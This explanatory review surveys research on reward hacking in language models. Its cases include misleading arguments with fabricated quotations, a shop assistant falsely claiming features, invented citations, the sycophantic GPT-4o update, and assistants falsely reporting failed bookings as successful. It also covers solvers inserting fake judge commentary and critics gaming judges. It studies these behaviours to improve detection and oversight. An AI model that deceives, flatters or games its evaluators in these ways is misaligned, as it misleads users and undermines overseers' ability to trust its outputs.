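The gold-label control suggests that the length limits do not explain everything. If it used the same shortened inputs, as seems likely, the limits alone did not make a model misleading, because false positives rose much less in that run. The model also became more accurate on the reading questions, so it must have been able to learn something from the minority of usable stories or from cues in the options. The missing text made correct answers hard but not impossible to learn, and a reward model without the story gave no incentive to learn them.

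### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This meant switching to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts to make the language model reason before choosing an option, instead of choosing first, and to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones for the reward model.

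Reward rose again, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%, and the model's answers were fairly evenly split between A and B. For this reward and task, the original experiment's set-up evidently caused its failure to improve accuracy.

In an intermediate run, the team kept the new model and prompts but brought back the two main faults, shortening the stories again and withholding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain in the corrected run. But the reward hacking, which the team defines here as accuracy falling while the reward rises, did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have had some effect, although the team's summary attributes the hacking entirely to the two faults. The check on quotations is an obvious candidate because it penalizes the trick the earlier model had used. The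 team had an academic budget and did not test these changes separately. Each run took eight A100 graphics processors about three days.

The fall in accuracy was a minor part of the original result, about two points in a model that was already hardly better than chance. The important finding was that people accepted more of the wrong answers. The re-examination had no human evaluators, so it did not test this. The intermediate run, in which reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, may well have produced a model that was more convincing to people but no more correct.

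Even the corrected model could have become more misleading when wrong. It gave 51 wrong answers per 100 before training and 28 after. If evaluators accepted these at the original study's rates for the general reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, the number of accepted errors would fall from about 24 to 20 per 100 answers. Users would be better off overall, but the remaining errors would be much harder to catch.

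The re-examination also covers only one of the three settings. Its criticism clearly applies to the task-specific reward model, which never had the stories either, but applies much less to programming. For programming, the team inspected the data and the length limits but did not train a corrected model. They wrote in their December 2025 version that they would be somewhat surprised if those limits explained most of the programming effect.

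### Whether the sophistry was unintended

The original authors replied in the same version. They described their study as a model organism, a model built to have a certain problem so that researchers can examine it. They said the flaws in the rewards were part of the design but deception was not, because they had not prompted the models to deceive, fine-tuned them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that if every exploitable reward counted as intent, much ordinary training on human preferences would count too.

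They also defended the set-up as realistic because common training libraries shorten long inputs, and many companies can't train on long ones, though the leading laboratories may be able to. Withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, as in earlier studies where judges assessed arguments about passages they could not read.

The defence of withholding the story from the reward model is only partly convincing. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier studies had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The people in this experiment had the passage, and even in three minutes a person can search it for a suspicious quotation. A reward model that cannot see the text is a much weaker check than a hurried reader. Shortening the stories is even harder to defend, because a developer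 who wants correct answers about a document would not knowingly hide most of it from the model.

Wen and colleagues have a better case on intent, since nobody in the study induced misleading behaviour on purpose. But their definition of unintended sophistry also requires it to arise from standard practice, and the misleading arguments in the reading task were an unplanned result of an unusual set-up. They now call intentionality a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line. The distinction between intended and unintended sophistry matters for detection because, in the same paper, a probe that detected an intended case almost perfectly did little better than guessing on the programs from this study.

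The human measurements are still valid despite the criticism, because the faults were in the training. The evaluators had full passages, the gold labels were sound, and people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. This supports the most doubtful step in the theoretical argument, that a trick which works on a proxy will also work on people. The clearest example is the general reward model, which was trained only on Chatbot Arena users' choices. The arguments it scored highly still misled paid readers who could consult the source. For reading, the study shows what can happen when the reward can't distinguish true support from false. It gives little idea of how often normal RLHF has this effect, or how large it is.

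The programming result is better evidence of unintended sophistry. Its reward resembled what people actually do, most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the gold-label control suggests that the length limits were not the main cause. However, the experiment had only ten evaluators, and the researchers wrote the reward by hand instead of learning it from preferences. This is closer to training a model on inadequate tests than to the usual form of RLHF, though inadequate tests are common.

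The faults also affect which features a detector should look for. A model that has seen only a tenth of a story has few real quotations to use, so the shortened inputs may explain much of the fabricated evidence in the reading task. A model with the whole text could more easily quote accurately but selectively, as the trained model did with the Belphins. A detector tuned to invented quotations might work well on these outputs but miss the errors of a model with full access to its sources. Showing human evaluators the wrong answers from the corrected run would test this directly and reveal whether false positives still rise when the reward model can read the story.

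## How preference training changes a model's claims and citations

Whether people accept a wrong answer depends partly on who they are, so some researchers instead check a model's statements against a record, such as a table of product features or a database of court cases. They can then tell which kinds of statement became more common after training, but not whether those statements misled anyone.

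### A shop assistant that learned to say yes

The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* simulated an online shop. The buyer sees only three products and their prices. The shop's assistant, a language model, also sees a table of features, and the buyer asks it about the one feature they need, such as an 8K screen. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions. The cheapest product had the feature in one version and lacked it in another, and in the third the table omitted that information. Another model classified each reply as yes, no or unsure.

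The assistants were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained them for *RLHS* on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. Both papers call this RLHF, but a larger Llama model played the buyer and supplied the preferences, so it was strictly RLAIF. The simulated buyer chose between conversations before finding out whether the product had the feature.

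The table shows how Llama 3's replies changed with training. Llama 2 changed in much the same way.

| Feature in the assistant's table | Says yes | Unsure | Says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The three cases were equally common, so a yes, the answer buyers wanted to hear, was correct 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. A no was correct 75% of the time before training and 79% afterwards, but it fell from 27% of replies to 11%. Theory predicts that a feature evaluators dislike will become rarer but stay trustworthy, as the no did here.

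Liang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the feedback caused the problem. They trained other models on preferences that the simulated buyer gave after seeing whether the purchase met the requirement. In a study with 200 people, half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. People rated the two almost equally at the end of the chat, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, but once they learned what they had bought, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second.

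### Measuring indifference to truth

A false yes could come from a model that has misread its table. To test for this, the *Machine Bullshit* team asked each model a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it assigned to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief p, from 0 to 1, and its claim y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Because y has only two values, the correlation can be written as

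r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

where q is the share of statements the model asserts and σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs. The table works this out for four invented statements about a vacuum cleaner and four ways of answering.

| Statement | Belief | Sincere | Indifferent | Lying | Overselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a HEPA filter | 0.9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
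| It is bagless | 0.7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| It runs quietly | 0.3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| It weighs under 3 kg | 0.1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Correlation r | | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.95 | 0.73 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

In the sincere column, the mean belief is 0.8 for asserted statements and 0.2 for denied ones. With q = 0.5 and σ = 0.316, r is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.316, or 0.95. The lying column has the same index, so the sign of r is needed to tell the two apart. A more practical weakness is that the index can partly miss a consistent bias towards good news, because it measures how loosely claims follow beliefs. In the last column, an assistant that oversells the product, denying only the least plausible statement, still gets a fairly low index. If it asserted all four statements, the index would be undefined, because a correlation requires some variation in the claims.

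Training raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. The models became much more likely to assert features that they rated as improbable when asked directly, so confusion doesn't explain most of the false claims. But the measure of belief is crude, because the direct question allowed only yes or no, even when the table did not specify the feature. The team acknowledges that the resulting probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

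The paper also reports indexes of 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o on another set of scenarios. The correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give 0.52 and 0.87, so the reported indexes aren't safe to use.

### Four kinds of misleading language

The team also had a model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for four kinds of misleading language:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent and appealing but has no useful content.
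- Paltering uses literally true statements to give a false impression, usually by leaving something out.
- Weasel words, such as "may help" or "experts say", avoid a firm statement.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

In one scenario, a buyer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two products that had one and pointed out the cheaper of them, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 product whose filter type was unspecified, calling it the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It mentioned the $302 product as another great option but didn't say that this one definitely had the filter. The team presents this reply as an example of paltering, though it also contains a weasel word, "may".

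All four kinds became more common after training. The table gives the increases in the shop and on BullshitEval, a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles. The increases are labeled as percentages in the paper but appear to be percentage points. The last column gives each kind's estimated effect on the buyer's result, which is scored from −1 (buying a product without the required feature) to 1 (buying the cheapest suitable one).

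| | Increase in shop | Increase on BullshitEval | Agreement between people (α) | Effect on buyer, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 0.18 | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 0.11 | −0.49 → −0.89 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 0.03 | −0.15 → 0.04 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 0.18 | −0.58 → −0.53 |

The increases were much smaller outside the shop where the models had trained, ranging from 4 to 10 points on a third set of questions, about politics. Empty rhetoric and weasel words also increased, but after training they did no measurable harm to buyers, while paltering did nearly twice as much harm as before. These estimates come from a regression on the judge's labels, so they show association, not causation. Even so, a detector that counted vague or flowery phrases would find many in the trained model's replies without identifying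 the replies that led to bad purchases.

People would struggle to label the harmful replies on their own. The team recruited 1,200 people and had ten of them judge each combination of scenario and category. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. The model judge matched the majority in 70% of cases for empty rhetoric and paltering, 83% for weasel words and 90% for unverified claims. It matched in every case where at least 80% of the raters agreed, but those were the easy cases. In a follow-up, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning first and then agreed with the judge 89–96% of the time. The team concedes that the reasoning probably influenced them.

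A prompt can also make a model produce more unverified claims, without any further training. When GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were told to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, their rates of unverified claims rose by 26 to 27 points. A high rate of such claims therefore doesn't show that preference training caused them.

### Invented citations

A reader who doesn't look up a citation is much like a buyer who cannot see the feature table. An invented source looks as good to that reader as a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training makes invented sources more common, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any answers.

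The 900 questions were divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. They were also divided equally into three types. Known-real questions asked for well-known sources. Obscure-but-real questions asked for sources that exist but have been cited fewer than 50 times, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. Unanswerable questions asked for sources that do not exist.

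Naboulsi put the questions to 12 models from three families, ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family included a pretrained base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, another after further preference training, and the final release. Each model answered every question under four different prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases and then with a model that could search the web, and counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation.

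On the obscure-but-real questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The base models' rate was low mostly because they seldom cited anything, and an answer without citations counted as honest. Depending on the model family, only 5–21% of base-model answers contained a citation, compared with 76–84% for the final releases.

Most of the rise in fabricated answers also came before preference training. Across all question types, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times after preference training and in the final release. Imitating written answers therefore accounts for most of the rise, and training for approval can explain only the increase from 10 to 17 times.

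The rates are uncertain because the checks made errors. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checks caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and about a fifth of the citations they flagged were real. Partway through the study, the checking model also became more likely to label citations as fabricated. A statistical test found no evidence that this shift differed between training stages, so comparisons between stages are more reliable than the rates.

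### When the user asks for sources

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the fabrication rate of post-trained models (all those past the base stage) rose 39.5 points, from 34.2% to 73.7%. The rate for base models fell 8.3 points, from 9.0% to 0.8%, because they mostly stopped citing. The difference between these changes is the study's 47.8-point interaction.

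Asking for citations did not lower the fabrication rate of every base model. Naboulsi later added three models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72%. The interaction across all 15 models was still 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models hardly changed.

Longer answers leave more room for mistakes, but length is not the main reason post-trained models fabricate more when asked for citations. When a control prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources, the models fabricated in about 45% of answers, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. The original plan, which accepted any citation that the databases had matched, gave a smaller gap of 13 points but supports the same conclusion. Naboulsi revised that plan after a hand check found that only 12 of 20 such matches were correct.

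The number of citations explains more of the effect. Across all models, answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 under the length control, and each extra citation could be fake. Adjusting for the number of citations cut the interaction in the 15-model analysis from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. This suggests that a good part of the effect comes from citing more, although the adjustment can't cleanly separate quantity from quality because the request itself causes the extra citations.

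Naboulsi had also predicted that, as training progressed, fabrication would rise fastest on the obscure-but-real questions, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. This did not happen. At each stage, the odds of fabrication rose 1.09 times as fast as on known-real questions, with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. With 15 models the ratio was 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction. The original design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, and the larger design had an 83% chance.

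The failed prediction is evidence against models learning to fabricate citations specifically when doing so is most useful. It is weaker evidence against a cruder form of reward hacking, in which models fabricate indiscriminately. An evaluator who never looks up citations rewards a fake equally on every question, so the idealized theory of RLHF predicts that the odds of fabrication rise by a similar amount wherever a model can cite. Naboulsi found roughly this for the two types of question that have real sources.

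Naboulsi built a simple preference model to test whether a careless evaluator would favour the trained models. Its only inputs were the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and journal names looked. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of a different family, OLMo 2. It favoured the final version 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this dropped to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, not how scholarly they looked. Because it was not trained on people's choices, the result shows that counting citations would favour the trained model, but not that any developer's reward model counts them.

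Instruction-following explains the same findings without any reward hacking. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model that complies with a request for two sources will invent them if it can't recall or look up suitable ones. The early rise during supervised fine-tuning fits this explanation well, and the length control doesn't rule it out. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training. The cause matters less to someone reading a single answer, who can catch invented sources by looking them up either way.

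### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case from a released product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account calls its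 explanation an early assessment and describes no training runs that isolate the effect of the ratings. Other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed.

In OpenAI's checks before release, the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when trials showed users kept coming back.

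The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The expert testers judged the model by other standards, so they were more useful.

### Ratings from users and ratings from annotators

Users rate the single answer they received, by their own standards and only if they want to, whereas paid annotators compare answers under written guidelines. Users often care personally about the subject, and they usually rate the advice before finding out whether it was good. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that user ratings are attractive to developers because they are free and reflect what customers like.

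*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter model partly on the hearts that users can add to its chatbot's replies. Users add a heart to only about one message in a thousand. Hearts were most common in emotional or personal conversations and often marked a friendly goodbye. A reward model trained on them penalized some justified refusals, since people rarely add a heart to a refusal.

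Han and colleagues combined this reward for hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the model on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Its score from the helpfulness reward model, which had learned from annotators, fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it said "bye" in 2.8% of messages instead of 0.7%, sometimes in reply to gibberish. Answer length barely changed, so a detector based on length would have missed these changes. The study did not measure factual accuracy, so it does not show whether the model made more convincing errors.

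In experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user ratings made false claims. In one experiment, a Llama 3 assistant tried to book a ticket but received an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. After training on these ratings, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

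In a set of therapy conversations, only some of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the prompts described these users as gullible or dependent. Even when they were only 2% of users, the trained model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. The models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Real users may be harder to identify than simulated ones whose prompts describe these traits, but a developer who looks only at average behaviour could miss a change that affects one user in fifty.

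## Training against a model judge, with and without an opponent

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers follow training more closely than user ratings do. A judge without the answer key decides whether to accept each solution, and its verdict is the reward. A program also compares the final answer with the key, but training never uses the result. Researchers can therefore check at any step whether the gap between the share of solutions the judge accepts and the share that are correct is growing.

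Developers who had an answer key would train on it, so these problems stand in for tasks that have no key. The key also covers only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning counts as correct if its answer happens to be right.

### Small models and frozen judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and training increased the likelihood of solutions that scored above the average for their problem. The judges were frozen, so training never changed them. The judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

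The table gives results for three judges from the same family, on 200 problems kept out of training.

| Judge's parameters | Model's parameters | Correct, step 0 → 150 | Accepted, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
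| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

In the second row, the judge accepts 91% of answers after training, but only 25% are correct, so at least 66% of all answers are wrong but accepted. Before training, that share was at least 24%. Across all 12 pairings of a model and a judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points. When the gold label was the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no detectable gain.

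Rising accuracy during training could have misled a developer about how much the judge was improving the model. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the model's solutions to its training problems became more accurate, in one case rising from 51% to 74%. These solutions were sampled randomly, whereas in the test on held-out problems the model always chose its most likely next word. In the four cases the study checked, training had mostly made the samples cluster around answers the model already favoured, so it made fewer careless mistakes, but its favoured answers were no better.

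The final false positive rate was about 50% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and at least 76% with every other judge. To compare judges that started at different rates, the study calculated a fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the current false positive rate and FPR₀ is the rate before training. Within each model family, the larger judge had the lower fooled fraction, but size alone predicted the fraction poorly across families. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model and judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2. Judges that better distinguished right from wrong answers before training were generally fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 between their initial AUROC and the fooled fraction.

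A judge's lead over the model it supervises may matter less than the judge's own ability. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet the smaller model fooled its judge about three times sooner. The study had only 12 pairings, too few to formally separate the two effects.

The wrong solutions that the judge accepted looked ordinary. In the one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, every earlier step was correct. The study examined 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the answer-checking program had marked wrong. In 127 of them, the first error was in the plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In another 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it was a misread quantity. Arithmetic slips were about as common with the strongest Qwen judge as with the weakest, so the kind of error did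 not indicate how good the judge was.

### A model that grades itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model judge its own answers to GSM8K problems and then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from accepting 72% of its own answers to accepting 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou had switched off the model's usual reasoning, which left many errors for training to work on.

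Since the model judged its own answers, it might have become a more lenient judge. To test this, Zhou gave the new answers to the original version of the judge. On a sample of 128 problems, that version accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. In a control run that rewarded correct final answers, accuracy rose by three points, with no similar rise in wrong answers accepted by the judge.

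The gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how many errors the model makes. If a is accuracy, f is the false positive rate and m is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − a. With reasoning on, accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap afterwards was only nine points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A small gap can mean that errors are rare, even if they are hard to catch.

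Judges from other families were also more likely to accept wrong answers after training. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. A panel that accepted an answer only if its Qwen, Llama and Gemma members all did accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Using the panel's verdict as the reward led to a larger increase, with the panel accepting 73% of wrong answers after training. The acceptance rate of a larger Qwen judge that had no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

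*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found less transfer between judges. Errors that fooled its weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and errors that fooled its stronger Qwen judges transferred only partly to the Llama judge. A second judge can therefore help, but it probably helps least against errors that have already fooled a good first judge.

Changing what the judge did was more effective than adding judges. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method requires a judge that can solve the problems, and this one got 93% of them right. The trained model's accuracy still did not improve, so a reward that resists hacking does not necessarily teach the model anything.

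Whether hacking appears also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the original experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no hacking, so a run without hacking is weak evidence that the next will also be free of it.

### What carries over to new questions

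Users will encounter a trick only if it works beyond the training problems. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with short factual questions. Two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and abstaining 0.5.

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that one question. Judges accepted wrong answers from models they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

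A judge's tendency to reject a whole kind of answer did carry over to the trained model. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. A Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, none of which appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right. A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same loss of answers because the judges shared the tendency. The refusals show how a few consistent mistakes by a judge can become a general rule in the trained model, though they aren't convincing errors themselves.

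Preferences about the form of an answer also carried over, since a model can apply them to any question. This may explain why judge hacking spread to new problems in the mathematics experiments, which measured acceptance and accuracy on problems outside the training set. A worked solution can vary in form much more than a one-line fact, so a model has more room to learn a general way of sounding right. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation directly.

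Many judges favour longer answers, so length is an obvious aspect of form to check. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. But hacked answers are not reliably long. In 11 of the 12 pairings in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than the wrong answers that did not, for example 124 tokens against 146. In the other pairing, where the judge was smaller than the model, they were about equally long, at 186 and 183 tokens.

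Zhou found that the Qwen model's accepted errors became shorter on average with training. In the three Gemma runs with hacking, outputs became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. The effect on length probably depends on what the judge rewards. A detector that treated long answers as suspicious would have worked on the Gemma runs but been misleading on most of the others.

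### Adding an opponent

In debate training, a second model argues to the judge that the first model's case is flawed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to defend assigned answers to reading questions. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four points. Training it for consultancy, where it argued alone, brought no such improvement.

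Much of debate's advantage in that experiment came from the judge reading both sides. When the judge read speeches from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, most of that advantage disappeared. Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, their experiment could not show whether debate improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that with much stronger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

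In the one-player version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the two-player version, a critic first wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge read both. The judge voted eight times, so if six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played solver and critic under different prompts, and training updated it in both roles.

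To track the judge's quality, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong. If a judge accepts 48 of 60 correct answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones, its MCC is (48 × 28 − 12 × 12)/2,400, or 0.50. If it starts accepting 28 of the wrong answers instead of 12, its MCC drops to 0.11.

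Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, but MCC also shifts slightly when the model's accuracy changes and the judge stays the same. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, its MCC is 0.49 when the model is right 65% of the time and 0.46 when it is right 75% of the time, so a drop of that size would not be evidence of hacking.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy the model lost by learning from a judge instead of the key. The critic's effect after the peak was more important. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the MCC fell, whereas with one, the MCC held up much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy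 has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

The two-point gain in peak accuracy is uncertain because it rests on only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. For debate, they also used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower training could delay hacking, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of having an opponent.

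In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave no improvement over the one-player version, which suggests that the critic has to adapt. However, Kenton and colleagues cite other researchers who used best-of-N selection to imitate debate training and found that optimizing the critic added little.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to more severe hacking later.

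### What the solver learned to write

In the one-player version, the solver learned to insert fake commentary from the judge or a critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such commentary, and by 60% nearly all did. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. In the two-player version, the fake commentary did not appear, but the solver still skipped steps.

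A person would probably notice such commentary at once, so this kind of judge hacking is a poor model of how an answer might mislead people. It is also much easier to detect than the fluent mistakes of the small Qwen models. A detector built on one kind of output could easily miss the other, even though both came from training against a judge on mathematics problems.

In the one-player version, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer could monitor these changes without gold labels. But when Kenton and colleagues used a deliberately weakened judge, its assessments became shorter whether or not there was a critic, so shrinking assessments alone do not show that accuracy is falling.

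The tricks generalized easily to new problems. The difference in reward between these and the training problems was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, more varied training problems might do little to prevent hacking.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. These solvers learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. This fits the theory that training produces convincing errors only where they are easier to find than better answers.

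### Why critics needed word limits

The critic can hack the judge too. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed when the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew longer, and because the judge was biased towards long text, the critic soon won on almost every problem. If a judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

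The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can tailor its objections to the solution, while the solver has to anticipate them. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalizing critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Training went similarly with all three limits. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error, so the limit can also keep useful information from the judge.

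Even with the limits, critics used bold type, capital letters and demands for rejection. Late in training, a critic told to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It behaved like a critic told to attack, because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie, since only the solver's first answer is used after training. That makes sense as long as the solver stays accurate. But the critiques are also optimized to persuade, so they could mislead someone who later used the trained critic to check answers.

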